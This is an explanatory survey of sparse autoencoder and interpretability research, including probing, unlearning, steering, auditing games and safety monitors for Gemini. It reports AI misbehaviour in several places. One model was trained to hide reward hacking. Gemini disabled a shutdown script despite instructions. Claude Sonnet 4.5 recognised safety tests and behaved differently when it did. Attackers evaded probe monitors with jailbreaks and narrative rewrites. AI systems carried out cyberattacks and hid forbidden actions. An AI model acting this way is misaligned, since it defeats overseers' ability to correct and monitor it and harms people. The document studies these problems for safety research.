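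*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that SAEs made such faults much easier to find in practice, because public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. A logistic regression probe also gives only one direction to inspect. If the false clue were only the second or third most important, a person studying that direction might miss it. The study measured accuracy but not how long a person takes to find a problem.

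### Where SAE probes did better

Anthropic had published a more encouraging result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used prompts written by a language model to train classifiers to recognise harmful prompts related to biological weapons. They added extra biology text to the training data for some of their SAEs. With max-pooling, the classifiers on SAE features matched or slightly outperformed those on raw activations on the machine-written test prompts. On prompts written by people, the classifiers on raw activations did slightly better.

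The largest difference appeared when the researchers translated test prompts into other languages or encoded them in formats such as base64. The SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. DeepMind's team had hoped for this kind of advantage. The living-room latent, by contrast, failed when the language changed.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that the slight overall advantage might come from a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking each neuron's highest value across tokens. This tends to work badly because single neurons rarely have a clear meaning, and a probe that learns which tokens matter might have done better. The two groups also used different data, and Kantamneni and colleagues could not check Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues called their work preliminary and described raw activations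 as a strong baseline that might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

They too found a false clue: one latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases they found by inspecting the raw activations were far less effective. So the researchers used the SAE to find a serious weakness in a classifier that did not use SAEs.

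Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a later result in favour of SAEs. The company had to train its personal-information detectors on synthetic messages alone, then use them on real ones. SAE probes lost much less accuracy between synthetic and real messages than probes on raw activations did, and they also did better than probes that learned which tokens to use.

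Goodfire suggested possible reasons why its result differed from DeepMind's but did not establish which mattered. Its SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model than most earlier SAEs, its probes classified each token instead of a whole prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. Although the SAE probes had beaten other probes, a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched them on one measure of recall and beat them on another.

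### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested whether SAEs could be used to change a model, rather than only read from it as probing does. They tried to make two small Gemma models unable to answer questions about hazardous biology while leaving the rest of their knowledge intact, using a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions.

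A model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for one model. They measured side effects by testing the model on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, and by checking how much worse it became at predicting ordinary web text.

Setting a latent for biology to zero had no noticeable effect, so the researchers forced it to a negative value whenever it would have been active. In one example, a latent for evolution and adaptation was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set it to about −20, the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99, rather than becoming unsure as someone who had forgotten the answer might. It still chose the right answer in 5 of the 24 possible orders of the options.

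To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues changed 10 to 50 latents at once. They compared the result with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous topics while trying to preserve them elsewhere. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but seemed to damage the prediction of web text less. They concluded that SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve a good deal to compete.

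They also tested whether the SAE's directions mattered or any large disturbance would work. They kept the biology latents as the trigger but pushed the activations in the directions of randomly chosen latents. In one model this worked much worse, as expected if the directions mattered. In the other it worked about as well, so the SAE may have served mainly to detect biology questions in that model. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later made a more favourable case for the approach.

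### Steering towards 500 concepts

The demonstration in which Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had made steering one of the best-known uses of SAEs, but it did not compare steering with a simple baseline, such as asking Claude to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

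In the steering test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. This penalises a method that makes the model mention the concept constantly but ruins the answer.

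Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. Except for the SAEs, most of the methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
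|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs were far worse than prompting at steering. They were closer to difference-in-means than the averages suggest, since difference-in-means won on only about 59% of the concepts, counting ties as half a win. SAEs steered better than the linear probe, even though the probe was among the best detectors, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for producing it.

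The detection scores reflect the quality of the latents' descriptions more than the quality of the SAEs. Language models wrote the descriptions automatically, and Wu and colleagues warned that these often focused on particular words and missed more abstract meanings. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so a method could do well on this test while capturing little of the text's meaning.

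Choosing latents differently also improved steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. After latents with little effect on the output were filtered out, SAEs were tested on the larger Gemma model. At one layer they scored highest among methods that act on activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score.

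Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Latents chosen this way came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but did worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA was scored on the original 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that matched a latent well. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on the original 500. They called steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

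### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues called their own probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They also cited the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and a study by the safety lab Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deception. In an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Nanda gave two further reasons for the change. He said that SAEs had shown many faults, such as missing features and latents that failed to respond to what they were supposed to represent, and that their few successes against baselines seemed narrow or contrived, except when the task was to discover something new.

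In one of those successes, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in code. The SAEs beat the baselines, but regular expressions are a simple concept that is easy for an SAE to capture. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should not have to search so hard for useful applications.

These studies were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both DeepMind's experiment and the study of 113 datasets, and Conmy worked on both DeepMind's experiment and the unlearning study. *AxBench* had no authors from DeepMind's team, but it used the team's *Gemma Scope* SAEs, as did much of the other work. A weakness in those SAEs could therefore have affected several results, although the repeated experiments on Llama make this less likely for probing. However, the researchers had little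 reason to want SAEs to fail. DeepMind's team had built many of them, and Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win.

DeepMind's team decided to give lower priority to fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. It would still use SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. It planned to explore what changes between two versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason step by step.

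Smith and colleagues predicted that SAEs and related methods would probably not transform interpretability any time soon, and might never do so. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not say that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They advised other SAE researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more time finding out what limited SAEs in practical tasks. They could not tell which faults were fundamental and which could be fixed, and said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the main ones. According to Nanda, team members disagreed about how much weight the harmful-request experiment deserved.

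## The dispute over what the negative results showed, 2025

DeepMind's announcement started an argument on the social network X, and Marks copied the argument into the comments under the post. The participants mostly accepted the measurements but disagreed about whether to blame SAEs, the choice of task or interpretability as a whole.

### What a sparse probe tests

Nanda said that people originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply and leave nothing out. He still thought the first hope was promising, and said DeepMind had tested the other two. Marks replied that sparse probing doesn't test them, because even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, a probe limited to a few of those latents might not generalise much better than a dense one.

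Suppose the harmful prompts in a training set share five signs, including violent words and a closing bracket, and a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A sparse probe limited to two latents might use the ones for violent words and the bracket. If new prompts lack the bracket, that probe loses half its evidence, while a dense probe that draws equally on all five signs loses a fifth.

So Marks thought the experiment tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This hypothesis is about classifiers in general and could be false no matter how good SAEs are. Marks found the arguments for it somewhat weak, but was glad that DeepMind had run the experiment.

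Nanda answered that if usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if they had performed nearly as well as linear probes, but he took the large gap as a sign that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

The five-sign example shows that a gap alone can't establish this, because a perfect SAE could also produce one. Better evidence is that even a dense probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the SAE's reconstructed activations. A perfect SAE would have reconstructed the activations exactly, so the SAEs must have caused the drop in performance.

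Marks also objected to blaming only SAEs. In Marks's view, poor reconstruction or unclear latents count against SAEs in particular, but when a method that involves no interpretability wins, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had believed. Marks counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers and never study the direction they find. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that he had become less confident in interpretability more broadly, and also that SAEs had delivered too little for the effort invested in them.

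How much the negative results should lower confidence depends on how typical the task is. DeepMind had thousands of labelled prompts, and a person can usually recognise a harmful request by reading it. In a follow-up post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argued that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. By that reasoning, interpretability was unlikely to show an advantage in detecting harmful requests.

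### Four explanations and Duhem's problem

Smith and colleagues listed four things that might have gone wrong, each with different consequences for SAE research:

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE might not isolate it, which could be a fundamental problem for the method |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | Better training might help |
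| The SAE is missing some of the relevant concepts | Better training might help |
| The SAE represents misleading clues as well as it represents genuine ones | Removing the latents for misleading clues might make SAE probes competitive |

They added a milder version of the first explanation, in which "harmful intent" is vague and depends on the values of whoever writes the labels. If so, it would be surprising that linear probes generalised so well. The team had in effect already tried the remedy implied by the fourth explanation when it cleaned up its data.

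The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. DeepMind's prediction had roughly this form:

good dictionary + simple concept + preference for genuine clues → the sparse probe wins

When the sparse probe loses, at least one assumption on the left must be false, but the result doesn't show which. Further experiments can narrow it down. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed about half the gap, so the original dictionary was part of the problem. Any of the four causes could still explain the other half.

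One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that an SAE could lose on the benchmark even if it described the model correctly. The SAE might have learned the model's own notion of harm, which might have a correlation of 0.98 with the notion behind the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objected to using the same layer for every task, because a model might represent a concept with a few clean features at one layer but not at another. Choosing the wrong layer would then hurt a sparse probe much more than a dense one.

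This problem only partly affects Nanda's practical argument. Someone who needs a detector today can choose the linear probe without knowing why the SAE performed worse. But the reason matters when deciding whether to spend another year improving SAEs, because better training would fix only some of these faults.

### The auditing game

One of the most encouraging results for SAEs in 2025 came from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the planted flaw. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei reported that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

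The auditing game is much closer to what safety researchers want than detecting a known concept, because the teams had to work out what was wrong. Smith and colleagues listed the potential for auditing as one of the "signs of life" for SAEs, and Nanda said the game was partly why he was excited about debugging tasks.

But semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was also a good baseline. Marks took this almost entirely as a reason for less confidence in interpretability as a whole, since it showed that investigators could understand the training data more easily than expected without looking inside the model. An outside auditor with only the model couldn't use this baseline, though, because it requires access to the training data.

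In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the flawed model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained it on invented documents that said reward models had 52 biases, such as favouring answers that put chocolate in recipes or ended with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases, and it also began to exploit some they had left out. Finally, they trained it to conceal its aim, after which an automated interrogator almost never got it to confess.

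Two indirect ways of questioning the model had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original version, but both essentially failed on the new one.

The researchers then applied an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They looked at the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies and found one that was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding pointless decimals or urging people to vote. The same latent responded to the invented documents, and seemed to connect behaviours that otherwise had little in common.

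An auditor might not have recognised this latent as relevant, because in the ordinary Llama model it mostly responded to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they had planted. They ran no auditing game and were unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team. Still, their SAE had not been trained on the flawed model or the invented documents, whereas the SAE in the original game had been trained on those documents. The replication therefore suggests that an off-the-shelf SAE can contain relevant information, but it does not show that investigators would find it.

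### Removing gender from a biography classifier

Marks was less interested in unexpected discoveries than many supporters of SAEs were, and guessed that they accounted for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Marks thought most of the value would come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data can isolate the reasoning people are worried about. For example, one model may give the answer it believes is correct, and another the answer it expects people to believe. If people are right about every training example, the two models behave identically in training.

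Marks and colleagues had built a small version of this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

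Their method, SHIFT, uses SAEs to find the latents that most affect the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects each latent and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the job. In this case, the researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. Retraining the classifier afterwards on the same biased data is optional.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

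| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, a rival method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Switching off 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using that data. Switching off neurons instead of latents worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons. They had wanted to choose them by inspection, as they had with the latents, but could interpret almost none of them.

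*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* cast doubt on what had looked like a clear success for SAEs. It reports an experiment that removed gendered pronouns and titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the result. Without an SAE, this classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. However, it used an earlier layer of the language model than SHIFT had. At SHIFT's layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

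The post also examined how SHIFT had worked. Ten of the 55 latents came from the start of the model, before it has combined information from different words. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognise individual words. The post attributed this to the dataset being too easy and didn't conclude that SHIFT was a bad method.

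Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and SHIFT can work without that knowledge. But Marks wasn't sure that interpretability was useful for discovering the gender cue, and had been more impressed that SHIFT could remove it without labelled examples that isolate it. Deleting words doesn't need such examples either. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks compared the case to saliency maps that merely detected edges. Marks would worry that SHIFT was only "fancy token deletion" until someone found a task on which SHIFT succeeded and deletion failed.

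The same post says that interpretability methods should beat other methods in a "fair fight", in which both sides have the same data and access. Marks accepted that SHIFT would lose to someone free to collect more biographies or generate artificial ones. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, another participant doubted that the restriction would matter in practice, since a developer who could afford a lot of interpretability work could probably also afford to create better data. This objection is persuasive for biographies, but less so for a model that tells people what they want to hear, because its developers may not know the right answers themselves.

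### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that the good and bad results for SAEs came from different kinds of task. SAEs had mostly done worse than baselines at probing, steering and unlearning, where researchers choose a concept in advance and then try to detect, promote or remove it. SAEs had done better when researchers had a question and wanted to find out which concept answered it. The concept may already be familiar to the researcher, who may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on a headline.

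One of their two main examples comes from earlier work by Movva and others on what makes headlines popular. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each latent to produce hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or older ways of finding topics did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

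The other example is a study by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and others of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "it", and the second ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by changing the activations. They used a method closely related to SAEs, which Peng and colleagues count as part of the same family.

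Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a latent for protests misses a third of the headlines about them. A detector that relies on it will get those headlines wrong. But if researchers use it only to come up with the hypothesis that protests predict clicks, they can then label all the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent.

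The distinction fits the question-mark latent that revealed a flaw in DeepMind's data, but it fits some other results less well. Anthropic's and Goodfire's classifiers gained from SAEs in certain conditions even though the researchers knew what they wanted to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods matched SAEs at finding false clues in datasets, which is a discovery task. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. But they drew the distinction after seeing most of the results, so the real test is whether SAEs continue to outperform strong baselines on new discovery tasks. A participant in the discussion of DeepMind's post compared SAEs to clustering, which gives a useful first look at data but often divides it in awkward places, and said it was unclear whether SAEs suggested better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's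 internals.

### Amodei's case for urgency and Hendrycks's case against the quest

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He argued that watching a model's behaviour isn't enough, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched.

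Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might be too late. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei urged other companies to invest more in it, and supported export controls on chips partly because they might give researchers more time.

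As evidence of progress, Amodei cited the millions of latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet, studies that traced a model's steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and the auditing game. He acknowledged that even a full list of concepts and circuits wouldn't by itself show how to reduce risks. His argument about timing explains why successful interpretability would be valuable, but it doesn't make success more likely. The comparisons with baselines were the main reason to doubt that SAEs would succeed.

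In May, the website AI Frontiers published a reply, Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Dan Hendrycks had been sceptical of interpretability for years. The essay argues that large AI models are complex systems like the weather, which scientists don't forecast by following every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, but a person can only take in something like a paragraph. Any explanation that short must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

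The essay also points to a poor track record. Besides the failures of saliency maps and SAEs, it cites a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind also spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that returns had been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should put less money into mechanistic work.

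The argument about size is a strong objection to explaining a whole model in a form that people can understand, but it is weaker against partial explanations. The teams in the auditing game needed to find one flaw, which they could do without compressing the entire model into a paragraph. The track record also mixes different kinds of methods, since saliency maps were not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense.

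Hendrycks preferred representation engineering, which he had helped develop. This top-down method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The success of linear probes gives it some support, because a probe also reads a pattern spread over many neurons. But difference-in-means finds such patterns as well, and in *AxBench* it too was less effective than prompting at steering models.

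## What DeepMind and Anthropic turned to instead, 2025–2026

While researchers argued over the SAE results, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to explain whole models. DeepMind's team helped put probes, the baseline that had beaten SAEs, into a product, and adopted rules for checking early whether a project is useful. Anthropic's team built new tools for reading activations and began working on safety problems that AI models were already causing.

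### Probes as monitors for Gemini

A company that runs a chatbot may want to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks. A second language model can read every prompt and flag the dangerous ones, but this can double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the chatbot. A probe costs far less because it reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) aimed to make probes good enough for a real product. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, and three of them, Engels, Nanda and Conmy, had taken part in the SAE comparisons the previous year.

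Their probes had to spot cyberattack requests among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. This is hard because people who defend computer systems or study security ask similar questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Attacks are also very rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many innocent users. The researchers therefore scored each method with a weighted average of its error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

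They chose each probe's cut-off on one set of prompts and tested it on another. These error rates therefore include errors caused by a badly placed cut-off, which the AUROC in DeepMind's earlier experiment did not measure.

The main technical problem was prompt length, since Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack request scores 5, each token of harmless computer code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a positive average. If the request comes with 100 tokens of code, the average is 2 and the probe catches it. If it comes with 900, the average is −0.4 and the probe misses it. In the real test, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

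A probe can instead use the highest score of any token, which extra code can't dilute. But among a million harmless tokens, a few may score high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 44% of the long harmless ones.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside the window and keeps the highest result. One odd token then matters less, and the rest of the prompt can't hide a short attack. These are some of the results:

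| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, spread over a conversation | Missed attacks, rewritten as narratives | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
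| Ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Highest-score probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 21.93% |

The attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. Training one on long prompts fixed its main weakness but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The window design did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

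The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. According to one of the paper's figures, they also perform better, but in the main results Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a lower weighted error than any probe. The differences are small and the error bars are wide, so "comparable", the paper's word elsewhere, is a fairer description.

The best results came from combining the two in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.05 is allowed through, one that scores 0.95 is flagged, and one that scores 0.5 goes to Flash. When only 8% of the prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone still had a lower error. The error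 bars overlap here too, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

Attackers can still get past these monitors. The window probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as narratives, the probe missed 42.5%, about twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also read only what the user writes, so they can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt.

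The choice of probe design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The gap between the best design and the averaging probe was more than 13 times the typical gain from choosing among starting points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs with language models, to search for new designs. It started from an attention probe and found a design with a weighted error of 2.53%.

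Google used these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Later in 2026, other companies used probes to watch for bad behaviour by the models themselves. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported that a model produces a clear internal signal when it cheats on a task to get a higher score, and that probes can detect this signal.

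### Long-term goals, proxy tasks and two-week limits

DeepMind's team explained its new approach on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and begun choosing problems by whether solving them would help the arrival of human-level AI go well.

Under this approach, a project starts from a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't test it directly and instead choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For instance, if the goal is to stop future models from recognising safety tests, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from recognising them.

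Success on a good proxy task should make researchers think they have moved closer to the goal. Reconstruction error didn't meet this standard. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected it, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on harmful requests and unlearning, even though the results were poor. It thought that without such tasks it would have struggled to conclude confidently that SAEs didn't justify the field's level of investment.

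A proxy task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to advance the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

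The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. In one of the team's projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Its instructions included a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

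This looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations. The model's compliance with the changed prompt is good evidence for their explanation, but they found it quickly because the model had written down its reasoning.

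For projects that start from curiosity, without a proxy task, the team recommends studying current models in realistic situations, where an unexpected finding is more likely to matter. Toy models, very small language models and model organisms need a stronger justification because their quirks may not carry over to advanced models. As an example, Nanda described reading records of Gemini 3's training to see what turned up.

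The team limits the time spent on exploration, aiming for two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. They may choose the task after seeing their results. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the deadline no more than once. Work that needs longer experiments, such as designing new kinds of network, can have a longer limit.

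These rules still allow complicated methods and research aimed at understanding. The team counts the auditing game as a good proxy task because it tests whether people can work out what is going on inside a model. The team also welcomes new methods, including those from ambitious reverse-engineering, if the standard methods have fallen short on an important task and the new ones do better.

The team changed direction for two reasons. More capable models were showing behaviour that safety researchers had previously only imagined, so they could now study it. The team also thought the field had produced useful partial results, but near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. It didn't rule out that more time and investment would change this. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field should do, but agreed that some researchers should continue with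 it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

DeepMind's favourite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

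Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering. As Nanda tells it, they took one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one activation from the other:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it took the tests:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the steering. With the direction subtracted, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

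The method is difference-in-means with a single pair of prompts. SAE directions did no better, although researchers had worked on SAEs partly to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda judged that ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing here. The case is weaker evidence against SAEs as tools for discovery, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to remove.

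The 8% is also an unreliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the steering as only a partial fix, so the model may still have recognised some tests, which would make the true rate higher. Steering can also disturb more than the intended concept, which could inflate the measured rate. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to treat the original 0% as a measure of how the model would behave outside a test.

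### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team also announced a change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

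According to Lindsey, Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for current safety work. The company wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey also worries that people may become less able to monitor models by reading their answers and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, people have a greater need for tools that read activations directly. The same trend could weaken the case for DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first, since its shutdown investigation relied on written reasoning.

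Real incidents have also created work for the team. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

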